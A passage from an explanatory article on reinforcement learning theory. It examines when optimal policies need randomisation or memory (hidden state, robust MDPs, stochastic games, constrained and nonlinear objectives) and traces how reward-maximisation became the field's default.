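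Economists call this time inconsistency. The agent abandons a plan it considered best, even though it has learned nothing new. It would gain by committing at step 0, for instance by signing a contract to climb at step 1. A constant discount factor prevents this conflict because each passing step multiplies the weights of all remaining rewards by the same number, 1/γ, so the ranking of the remaining plans stays the same.

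Needing a clock is different from being time-inconsistent. An agent with a fixed deadline needs a clock, but the rest of its plan is still best if it reconsiders halfway through. The agent that never climbs doesn't use a clock. It faces the same calculation at every step and always harvests, so its behaviour is deterministic and stationary, but it isn't optimal.

### Hidden state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the state. For example, a robot in a building may see only the walls around it, and many corridors look alike.

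Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A is right in one state and action B is right in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is.

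An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. One that can't see it, and has no memory, must use the same rule every time. If it always plays A, it earns R at most once. It is then in the state where B is right, and it earns −R for ever. Always playing B fails in the same way. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it earns 0 on average in either state. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in each state, the expected returns are:

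| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| always A, or always B | −9 |
| a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 9 |
| the right action every time, for an agent that sees the state | 10 |

As Singh and colleagues point out, increasing R makes the gaps between these policies as large as we like.

Tossing a coin at every step earns 0, although always playing A and always playing B each earn −9. The argument that a random choice can't beat the best action doesn't rule this out, because it takes the value of each action in a state as given. Here, the agent's choice of probabilities also determines how often it is in each of the states that produce the same observation. An agent that tosses the coin only once, and then always plays A or always plays B, still gets −9.

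The best policy uses memory but not chance. The agent remembers its last action and plays the other one. This works because after the agent plays A, it is always in the state where B is right, either because A was right and moved it there or because A was wrong and it was there already. Alternating can lose reward only on the first move, where no policy can do better than guess.

The same approach works in general. The agent can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given its history of observations and actions. The current belief and the next action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next belief, so beliefs are the states of a new, fully observed MDP. This MDP may have infinitely many states, but the contraction argument still applies with discounting, finitely many actions and bounded rewards. Some optimal policy therefore takes a definite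 action for each belief. This policy is deterministic but history-dependent, because the agent calculates each belief from its history.

Keeping track of beliefs can be expensive, so designers often settle for a policy that looks only at the current observation. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, calculate how much chance such a policy may need. A deterministic policy gives positive probability to one action per observation. If U is the number of ambiguous observations, those that can come from more than one state, and A is the number of actions, then some optimal stationary policy has at most

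U × (A − 1)

positive probabilities beyond these. This is just enough to allow every action at each ambiguous observation and a single action everywhere else. When no observation is ambiguous, the bound is zero and the policy is deterministic, as the classical theorem requires. For the example with two states, it is 1 × (2 − 1) = 1, which allows one coin toss between A and B.

The bound doesn't depend on the rewards, and Montúfar and colleagues prove that it can't be lowered in general. In one of their examples, n states look the same to the agent, but each has a different right action among the n available. The right action earns +1 and sends the agent to a random state, while every other action earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The best stationary policy chooses among all n actions with equal probability.

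If the agent can use only its current observation, there may also be no policy that is best for every observation. Singh and colleagues describe a POMDP in which the agent's choice of action matters at only one observation. Choosing one action more often there raises the value of a second observation but lowers the value of a third, so no stationary policy maximises both values.

### Unknown environments

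An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards is in much the same position. Suppose it assigns a probability to each of several possible MDPs. We can put these MDPs side by side in one large model and hide from the agent which one it is in. Suilen and colleagues describe this construction for environments that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities.

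The problem is then a POMDP, and an optimal policy for it is called Bayes-optimal. For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can press one of two buttons at each step. The safe button always gives a reward of 1. The risky button gives either 3 every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. Always pressing the safe button has an expected return of 10, and always pressing the risky one has an expected return of 15. The agent does better if it presses the risky button once, then continues if the reward is 3 and switches if it is 0. The expected return is then (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5.

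This agent explores without choosing at random. It tries the risky button because the information is worth more than the reward it may lose, and it bases its next action on what it has seen. Maximising expected reward never requires an agent with full memory to choose at random. Learning algorithms often explore at random as a practical shortcut, because exact Bayes-optimal policies are usually too hard to compute.

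The answer changes if the agent has no probabilities for the different environments and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Robust MDPs model this case with an imaginary opponent, called nature, that picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. An example from Suilen and colleagues has, in essence, two outcomes, worth 50 and 100. Nature chooses a probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a leads to the outcome worth 50 with probability x, and action b leads to it with probability 1 − x. If the agent always takes a, nature can limit its expected value to 55 by choosing x = 0.9. If it always takes b, nature can do the same by choosing x = 0.1. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b after nature has fixed x, its expected value is 75 whatever x is.

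The agent may need to randomise because a single x governs both actions. Suilen and colleagues summarise results by Wiesemann and others on discounted problems in which nature must choose once and for all. If nature chooses separately for every state and action, a deterministic stationary policy is enough. If its choices for different actions in the same state are linked, the agent may have to randomise. If its choices in different states are also linked, the agent may need both randomisation and the full history, because what happens in one state can give information about another.

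### Opponents

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that the agent will play rock can play paper and win every time. If the agent picks each move with probability 1/3, it breaks even on average against any opponent. The agent therefore has to randomise to get the best guarantee. If the opponent instead follows a fixed, known stationary policy, the game is an ordinary MDP, and the agent can play optimally without randomising.

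A stochastic game extends an MDP to several players whose combined actions determine the rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, for two players with directly opposed interests who choose their actions simultaneously. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) state in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that each player has an optimal stationary policy when rewards are discounted and that, when the game has a deadline, each has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time left. In both cases the policy may have to be randomised.

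Stationary policies remain sufficient because most of the earlier proof still applies. In the Bellman equation, we replace the largest value among the actions with the value of a one-round game, which is the most a player can guarantee when allowed to randomise. The new operator is still a contraction. But optimal play in a one-round game may be random, so the proof no longer yields a deterministic policy. If the players take turns and see each other's moves, they have nothing to conceal. Brázdil and colleagues note that in finite games of this kind, both players have deterministic stationary optimal policies.

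Stationary policies are enough for a single agent who maximises average reward, and for two players with discounted rewards, but not for two players with average rewards. The standard example is the Big Match, in which the opponent picks 0 or 1 each round and the agent tries to guess which. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. The first time the agent guesses 1, its score for that round becomes its score for every later round.

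With a known deadline, the agent can guarantee half the points on average by guessing 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain. With discounting, it can guarantee the same by guessing 1 with a constant probability of (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 when γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, this probability shrinks to zero. So no single policy is optimal for every γ near 1, and the argument from Blackwell optimality fails. The limiting policy never guesses 1, so it scores zero against an opponent who always picks 1.

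Giving the agent a clock doesn't help. Suppose the agent fixes in advance its probability of guessing 1 in each round. An opponent who knows these probabilities can pick 0 until there is almost no chance that the agent's first guess of 1 is still to come. If the agent guesses 1 before then, it is wrong and gets nothing from then on. If it doesn't, the opponent switches to 1, and the agent will almost certainly keep guessing 0 and scoring nothing.

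The agent needs to respond to what the opponent has done. Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy in 1968 that guarantees an average as close to one half as we like. It tracks how many more times the opponent has picked one number than the other, and is more likely to guess 1 when the opponent has picked 1 more often. This count has no upper limit, so for decades it was an open question whether a finite memory would be enough. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2023), in *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory*, proved that a clock and two memory states are enough, even though a clock alone or a finite memory alone can guarantee nothing.

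This policy also uses chance to update its memory, and the opponent must not see the result. Hansen and colleagues (2025) prove that if the opponent can see the memory, no finite number of settings guarantees anything in the Big Match. The number of settings has to grow with the number of rounds, but roughly logarithmic growth is enough to get near the best guarantee in every finite stochastic game with two opposed players.

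### What the agent needs in each case

The table gives what an agent may need in the worst case. Many particular problems are easier.

| Assumption dropped | Chance | Memory | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting or a deadline, in favour of average reward | no | no | many wasteful policies are also optimal |
| A known deadline, if the policy must do well at all long deadlines | – | – | a best policy may not exist |
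| Finitely many states and actions | sometimes, if rewards have no upper limit | no general rule | a best policy may not exist |
| A constant discount factor, with a plan fixed in advance | no | a clock | an agent that keeps revising its plan may be time-inconsistent |
| A visible state, if the agent can use its whole history | no | yes | the belief replaces the state |
| A visible state, if the agent can use only the current observation | yes | not available | no policy may be best for every observation |
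| A known environment, with a probability for each possibility | no | yes | same as a hidden state |
| A known environment, with a worst-case guarantee | yes, if nature's choices are linked | yes, if they are linked across states | – |
| No opponent, with simultaneous moves and discounting | yes | no | – |
| No opponent, with simultaneous moves and a deadline | yes | a clock | – |
| No opponent, with simultaneous moves and average reward | yes | yes | there may be only near-optimal policies |

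## Why did reward become the default in reinforcement learning?

The theorem that an agent maximising discounted reward needs neither chance nor memory made simple algorithms possible, which helps explain why reward has stayed the default. But it was not why researchers first chose reward. The mathematicians who developed the theorem took the maximisation of income as given, and the founders of reinforcement learning were building agents that pursue rewards before they made much use of it.

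### How the theorem developed

Richard Bellman began working on sequences of decisions in 1949 at RAND, an American research institute. In recollections quoted by his co-author Dreyfus, Bellman says that a colleague suggested the topic and that he named it "dynamic programming" in 1950. The term covers methods such as backward induction, which solve a sequence of decisions by working out what each state is worth. Bellman published a book on the subject in 1957. The goal was typically to maximise expected income or minimise expected cost, though *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes* (Bellman, 1958) gives minimising an expected value as only one of two possible goals.

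Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, had already studied the more general problem of two opponents who act simultaneously. In his games, play may stop after any round. If the chance of stopping is 1 − γ, the players reach a payoff t steps away with probability γᵗ, so stopping has the same effect as discounting. Shapley proved that each player has an optimal stationary policy, possibly a randomised one, and Kalogiannis (2021) goes through the proof in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. An MDP is a stochastic game with a single player, as Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. A single player has no need to randomise, so Shapley's result covers the discounted half of the classical theorem, though researchers noticed this only later.

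In 1960 Ronald Howard published policy iteration, an algorithm that improves a stationary policy step by step. He had devised it to decide which Sears customers should get a catalogue. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credits Howard with solving the discounted problem, and treats maximising total expected income as part of the problem's definition. Ogawara (1964), in *A Note on Discrete Markovian Decision Processes*, remarks that Howard's and Blackwell's method seems to assume that an optimal policy repeats the same decision rule at every step, and adds that for γ below 1 this follows easily from Blackwell's theorems. At this stage, repeating one rule looks more like a working assumption than a reason for choosing to maximise expected income.

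Blackwell then studied when memory is useless. Suppose you observe both x and y before choosing an action, but your income depends only on y and the action. According to the abstract of his 1964 paper, reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell proved that if x and y come from a known probability distribution, you gain nothing by letting your choice depend on x. In a decision process, x can stand for the past and y for the current state. In 1965 he extended the discounted theory to infinitely many states, where some stationary policy gets arbitrarily close to the best possible return from a given starting distribution. In 1970 he proved that if an optimal policy exists, so does an optimal stationary one.

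### From animal learning to decision processes

Reinforcement learning also has roots in psychology. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike studied how cats learn and concluded that animals tend to repeat responses that lead to satisfaction and drop those that lead to discomfort. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes this "law of effect" as an early inspiration for the field.

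Sutton and Barto (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trace their interest in reinforcement learning to late 1979, when they were working on a project about A. Harry Klopf's ideas. They came to think that researchers had neglected the simple idea of a "hedonistic" system that changes its behaviour to maximise a special signal from its environment. They thank Chris Watkins and three others for helping them see the value of connections to dynamic programming.

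Watkins gives his own account in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*. In 1987, Sutton gave him a 1983 paper in which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson described a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins admired the algorithm but couldn't see what theory explained why it worked. He found one in a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus in his company's library. The book's methods required complete knowledge of the MDP, so he asked how an animal living inside an MDP could learn a good policy from experience.

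Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), is consistent with his account, which is useful to know because people may tidy up such stories decades later. The thesis begins with animal behaviour, argues that MDPs are a good general model of an animal's choices, and then looks for plausible ways to learn optimal policies. It treats memory as a property of the learning method, in that an animal using the method would not have to remember situations and actions for more than a short time.

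The claim that the theorem made reward the default is therefore a later inference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) come close to making it in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They write that adopting the MDP lets researchers import fundamental results, and their first example is that every MDP has a deterministic, stationary optimal policy. In their view, this has encouraged researchers to think of learning as the search for a fixed solution. But they treat the belief that rewards can express all goals as a separate assumption. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise uses the theorem to justify considering only policies that depend on the current state, not to justify reward.

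### How algorithms use the theorem

The theorem greatly reduces the number of policies an algorithm has to consider. Suppose an agent starts in Low with ten steps left. Depending on its earlier actions, it could face any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories, with two actions available in each. That makes 2¹⁰²³ deterministic history-dependent policies, a number with 308 digits. A deterministic time-dependent policy needs only one choice for each of the two states at each of the ten steps, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million.

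With discounting and no deadline, there are infinitely many possible histories, but the algorithm needs to consider only |A|^|S| tables, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, that is still far too many to try one by one.

One number for each state-action pair is enough to find the best table. This number, q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. The agent can act optimally by choosing an action with the largest number in each state, even without a model of where the actions lead. In a 1990 conference paper, Sutton gives a related reason for using dynamic programming in planning, which is that it need not consider the huge number of possible sequences of events.

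Policy iteration finds the best table by alternating between two steps. It first calculates the value function of the current policy. Then, in each state, it checks whether the agent would do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the current policy. If so, it switches to the best such action. Suppose we start with the policy that always harvests, which is worth 10 from Low and 12 from High.

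| State | Action | Worth of taking it once, then always harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Low | harvest | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Low | climb | 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| High | hold | 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 |
| High | harvest | 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 |

The algorithm switches to climbing in Low and holding in High, which is worth 18 from Low and 20 from High. When it repeats the test with these values, neither alternative is better, so it stops.

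We tested each change on its own, but improvements of this kind can always be combined without lowering the value of any state. Taking the new actions for one step and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as the old policy from every state. That includes the state where the agent lands after one step, so taking the new actions for two steps is at least as good as taking them for one, and so on. In the lake, changing only the action in Low gives values of 14.2 and 15.8, and changing only the action in High gives 10 and 20. Neither change lowers either value, and making both changes raises both values.

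Each round of policy iteration therefore either improves the policy or leaves it unchanged. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the algorithm must stop, and when it does, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. This reasoning fails when the agent can't see the full state, because a change that helps in one state may hurt in another that looks the same.

Q-learning, the algorithm in Watkins's thesis, estimates the numbers q(s, a) without knowing the transition probabilities or rewards in advance. It keeps a table Q of estimates. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

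new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the estimate of the action's value from the latest step, r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), minus the old estimate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed, makes similar corrections.

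Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, and the table currently says:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | harvest: 10 | climb: 6 |
| High | hold: 12 | harvest: 11 |

The agent climbs from Low, receives 0 and lands in High, where the larger entry is 12. The new estimate for climbing is

6 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 12 − 6) = 8.4

If the agent climbs from Low twice more while the other entries stay the same, the estimate rises to 9.6 and then 10.2, so climbing now looks better than harvesting.

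The update uses the best entry for High, regardless of why the agent climbed or what it does next. Q-learning can therefore learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, including old records or a human's actions, which is called off-policy learning.

A single table of estimates also serves every starting state. In one of Watkins's teaching examples, an agent moves around a grid of 500 by 500 cells and jumps to a random cell whenever it reaches the target. Every journey improves the same table. Watkins sketched a proof in his thesis that the estimates converge to the correct values, and he and Peter Dayan published a full proof in 1992. The proof requires, among other things, that the agent keep trying every action in every state.

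### Why agents act at random during training

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never have made the update above. In Low, it would harvest, because 10 is more than 6. Its estimate would stay at 10, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so it would keep harvesting for a return of 10 and never learn that it could have earned 18.

A common remedy is the ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate but chooses at random with a small probability ε. Watkins uses ε = 0.1 in his grid. In the lake, an agent that does this after learning the correct values picks the wrong action 5% of the time. Each mistake lowers the return by 0.8, so the agent's expected return from Low is 18 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.6. The Q-table still gives the correct value of 18 and the deterministic policy that achieves it. The agent can stop choosing at random once training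 is over.

An agent can explore without choosing actions at random. If all its value estimates start out too high, it will try each action until experience brings that action's estimate down. Watkins says this works well in a small grid but makes an agent explore far too much in a larger one. He describes reinforcement learning as only half of an algorithm and the control of exploration as the other half.

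Policy-gradient methods have another reason to use chance. Instead of choosing from a table of values, they adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in small steps. Suppose the agent always holds in High and climbs from Low with probability p. At γ = 0.9, its value from Low is

(1 + 17p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

This is 10 when p = 0, about 17.3 when p = 0.5, and 18 when p = 1. The slope is positive throughout, so an algorithm can approach the policy that always climbs by repeatedly increasing p a little. If only deterministic policies were allowed, p could only be 0 or 1, and the algorithm would have no slope to follow.

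### Other explanations for reward

Influenced by psychology, early researchers wanted an agent that learns from something like pleasure and pain. But psychology's law of effect doesn't involve adding up rewards, discounting them or maximising an expected value. Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and management, had goals of this form because companies already add up income and costs.

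Games are another plausible influence, because they come with scores. Of the nine case studies listed in Sutton and Barto's 2016 draft, five involve games: backgammon, checkers, Go, video games and betting in a quiz show. But many of the best-known successes came after researchers had settled on reward, so games probably did more to keep reward popular than to establish it. Google DeepMind's program for Atari games, for example, which Royal Holloway dates to 2014, appeared 25 years after Watkins's thesis.

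Reward is also convenient for the designer. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto describes trial and error as a search for something that yields a high evaluation. To evaluate behaviour, a designer only has to recognise a good result, without knowing which actions would produce it. But a single score for the whole trajectory would be just as convenient in this respect, and it need not be a sum of Markov rewards.

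Dynamic programming is best at explaining the need for a sum of Markov rewards, because policy iteration and Q-learning both rely on such a sum. The guarantee of a simple optimal policy can't be the whole reason for the default, though. Maximising average reward offers the same guarantee, yet discounted reward is more common, probably because the contraction property makes it easier to analyse and compute. Not everyone prefers discounting. Sutton and Barto's draft follows its treatment of average reward with a section called "Deprecating the Discounted Setting".

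## Which objectives need randomised policies?

An agent that maximises a Markov reward never needs to choose at random. But people may also want it to limit the time it spends on some action, copy a person's habits, or visit every part of a building. We can find out which of these goals need a randomised policy by using the occupancy measure to look at everything the agent's policies can achieve.

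### How a policy divides its time

The occupancy measure of a policy gives the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the process stopped after each step with probability 1 − γ, d(s, a) would be the probability that the agent's last step was taking action a in state s.

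For the lake with γ = 0.9 and a start in Low, the shares are:

| Policy | Low: harvest | Low: climb | High: hold | High: harvest | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always harvest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| climb, hold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 18 |
| climb, harvest | 0 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 | 14.2 |

The fourth deterministic stationary policy harvests in Low and holds in High. It never reaches High from Low, so its shares are the same as those in the first row.

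An agent can't choose the shares freely, because it has to get to a state before it can act there. For each state s′,

Σ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over all state-action pairs. These are the flow equations. The left side is the time spent in s′, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s′ or by moving there from somewhere else. For High under "climb, hold", the equation reads 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9).

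*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses these equations to show that memory doesn't add any new occupancy measures. Take any policy, with as much chance and memory as we like, and write d(s) for the total time it spends in state s. Then define a stationary policy by

π′(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

and let it do anything in states that the first policy never visits. For a fixed stationary policy, the flow equations have only one solution. The shares of the original policy solve the equations for π′, and so do the shares of π′ itself, so the two are the same. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the corresponding result for continuous state spaces.

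For example, the earlier agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to harvest for ever or to climb and then hold for ever. On average, it spends 50% of its discounted time harvesting in Low, 5% climbing and 45% holding. A stationary policy that climbs from Low with probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, and always holds in High, divides its discounted time in the same way. Both policies have an expected return of 14. Only the first has a positive probability of keeping the agent in Low for ever, but an objective that depends only on the occupancy measure gives both policies the same value. For all such objectives, an agent that can choose at random at each step needs no memory.

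### Why rewards lead to a corner

The non-negative solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a polygon or a cube. For the lake, this polytope is a triangle. We can draw it with the share of time spent holding on the horizontal axis and the share spent harvesting in High on the vertical axis. The three policies in the table correspond to the corners (0, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.474). The flow equations fix the other two shares, so every point in the triangle corresponds to exactly one occupancy measure.

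The corners of the set of occupancy measures always come from deterministic stationary policies. An occupancy measure must satisfy one flow equation for each state the agent visits. If it has more positive entries than equations, we can change those entries slightly in either of two opposite directions without breaking any equation. The measure is then the midpoint of a line segment in the set, so it isn't a corner. A corner therefore has no more positive entries than visited states. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic.

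The expected return is

1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in s. This is linear in d, so the return of a weighted average of corners is the same weighted average of their returns, and it can't exceed the highest of them. This gives a second proof that a reward objective has a deterministic stationary optimal policy, at least from a given start. In the lake, the return is 10 plus about 8.9 times the share of time spent in High, which is highest at the corner for "climb, hold".

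A general objective may prefer a point that isn't a corner.

### Limits on what the agent does

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping others above or below set limits. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

Suppose that holding in the lake requires a patrol boat, which is available for only 45% of discounted time. This limit cuts off the triangle's best corner, "climb, hold", which needs the boat 90% of the time. The best deterministic stationary policy still allowed is "climb, harvest", which earns 14.2. The best remaining point is halfway along the edge between these two policies, where the agent always climbs from Low and holds in High with probability 19/29, or about 0.66. This randomised policy uses the boat exactly 45% of the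 time and earns 16.1.

The agent can reach the same point by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between "climb, hold" and "climb, harvest". The probability of holding in High is 19/29 rather than 1/2 because an agent that always holds spends more time in High than one that keeps harvesting. The limit applies only on average, and a limit on every trajectory would be a different objective. After the toss, the agent needs the boat 90% of the time in half of the trajectories and never in the other half.

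With constraints, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. In the boat example, an agent that started in High and still held with probability 19/29 would need the boat 50% of the time and break the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives another example, in which an agent in the left-hand state can stay, for no reward, or move right. Moving right gives 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. In the right-hand state, the agent can only stay, which gives 1 on both rewards. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left three times out of four, always moving breaks the limit, and always staying gives an average main reward of 0.25. Staying with probability 2/3 just meets the limit and raises that average to 0.5. If the agent starts on the left nine times out of ten, the best probability of staying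 rises to 8/9.

**A penalty doesn't remove the need for chance.** Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty for using the boat. If the penalty is less than 8/19 (about 0.42) for each step of holding, the agent does best to hold all the time, and if it is more, the agent does best never to hold. At exactly 8/19, every point on the edge between these two policies has the same value. The policy we want is then optimal, but so are a deterministic policy that breaks the limit and another that gets less reward than it could. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this happens whenever chance is necessary. The penalty combines several rewards into one, and a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

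With K constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most K extra actions in total, beyond the one that each visited state needs. This is because the best point is a corner of the part of the polytope that satisfies the constraints. The earlier argument that counted positive entries still works there, but with up to K more equations, so up to K more entries can be positive. With a single constraint, such a policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

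Alternatively, the agent can choose at random among at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies at the start and then stick to its choice. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove a version of this for undiscounted total costs. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) refines the bound for long-run average costs. If the constraints that bind at the optimum span only r dimensions, r + 1 policies are enough, so slack or duplicate constraints don't raise the bound. According to the Georgia Tech talk abstract *Splitting Randomized Stationary Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, one can also order the policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. The two policies in the lake example differ only in the state High.

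The two methods differ greatly in how many random choices they involve along a trajectory. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) points out that a randomised stationary policy may have to draw at random infinitely often, whereas other optimal policies need no more random draws than there are constraints. Roijers and colleagues describe a result of this kind by Feinberg and Shwartz, in which an agent with K constraints needs at most K random actions, all within some finite number of steps, and then follows a deterministic stationary policy.

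### Objectives that favour a mixture

Other objectives replace the linear return with a curved function f of the occupancy measure. If f is concave, its value at a mixture of two measures is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at the two. Concave objectives therefore tend to favour points inside the polytope, although the optimum can still be a corner. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) treats exploration, imitation and safety as problems on the occupancy polytope.

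**Visiting states evenly.** An agent that explores without a reward might maximise the entropy of its state visits, −Σ d(s) log d(s), which is largest when it spends equal time in every state. In the lake, an agent that follows "climb, harvest" comes close, spending 47.4% of its time in High. It spends exactly 50% of its time there if it always climbs and then holds in High with probability 1/9.

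Randomising can make a large difference. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which the agent should spread its time evenly over both actions. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives the highest, log 2.

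**Matching a demonstrator.** In imitation learning, the objective can be to make the agent's occupancy measure as close as possible to a demonstrator's, for instance by minimising the squared distance between them. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, the agent can copy it without randomising. But suppose half of the records from the lake come from someone who climbs and holds, and the other half from someone who climbs and harvests. The average of their measures is the midpoint of the edge, so the best stationary imitator holds in High with probability 19/29. Neither person behaves this way, but the imitator's measure is the same as that of the combined records.

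**Rewarding randomness directly.** Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds a bonus to each reward for the entropy of the agent's choice. The agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + τ H(π(· | sₜ)))], where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The positive temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. Bagatella and colleagues note that this objective isn't linear in the occupancy measure, because the bonus depends on the policy.

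To find the best policy, write q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s and then acting optimally, including all later bonuses. Now move a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. Per unit of probability moved, the expected value rises by q(s, a) − q(s, b), and the entropy changes by log π(b | s) − log π(a | s). At the optimum the two effects cancel, so

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp([q(s, a) − q(s, b)] / τ)

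The policy is therefore a softmax policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). It gives every action, however bad, a positive probability, because entropy rises very steeply as an unused action's probability increases from zero.

In the lake at γ = 0.9, the better action in each state is worth 0.8 more than the other. This gap is the same at every temperature τ because the bonus raises the value of both states equally. The agent therefore picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8/τ)).

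| Temperature τ | Probability of climbing in Low and of holding in High | Expected return from Low, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 14.2 |

Bagatella and colleagues prove that softmax policies can also come arbitrarily close to the optimum for any objective that is a differentiable function of the occupancy measure. This is because any stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax policy for some reward, and such policies can approximate every stationary policy arbitrarily well. The result guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but we still have to search for it. A penalty for moving away from a base language model leads to a similar formula, in which the base model's probabilities multiply the exponentials.

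### Nonlinear objectives that need no chance

A nonlinear objective f doesn't need randomness if it is convex. The value of a convex function at a mixture is at most the average of its values at the points mixed. Every occupancy measure is a mixture of corners, so f can't be larger there than at the best corner. Some deterministic stationary policy is therefore optimal, just as for a reward.

One kind of risk-averse objective is convex in the occupancy measure. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies risk measures to the rewards that an agent receives over its discounted time. One such measure is the average reward in the worst quarter of that time. The paper writes each measure as the maximum, over a number t, of an ordinary expected reward that depends on t. For each t, this expected reward is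 linear in the occupancy measure, so the maximum over t is convex.

In the lake, always harvesting gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the average over the worst quarter is 1. "Climb, hold" gives 0 for 10% of the time and 2 for the rest. Its worst quarter is 10% at 0 and 15% at 2, an average of 1.2. If the agent chooses between the two policies by tossing a fair coin at the start, it gets 0 for 5% of the time, 1 for 50% and 2 for 45%. The worst quarter then averages 0.8, less than under either policy alone, so this agent does best to climb and hold without randomising. This calculation uses the rewards at single steps. Being cautious about the total return of a trajectory is a different objective, which may require memory.

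### Several rewards at once

When a designer cares about several rewards, such as a transport system's speed and its pollution, the simplest approach is to weight them and add them up. The result is an ordinary reward, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. But Roijers and colleagues point out that weights can't express every preference. They describe a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. If the three options yield, say, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no choice of weights makes the third best, even though the owner may prefer it to satisfy different clients.

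An owner who likes balance could also toss a coin between the first two places, which yields (5, 5) on average. Whether this is better depends on what the owner wants to balance. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns for the two rewards, and let f be a function that combines them, such as the smaller of the two. There are three different objectives:

- f(E[G₁], E[G₂]) combines the expected returns.
- E[f(G₁, G₂)] combines the returns of each trajectory and then takes the average.
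- The third applies f to the pair of rewards at each step, and then takes the expected sum.

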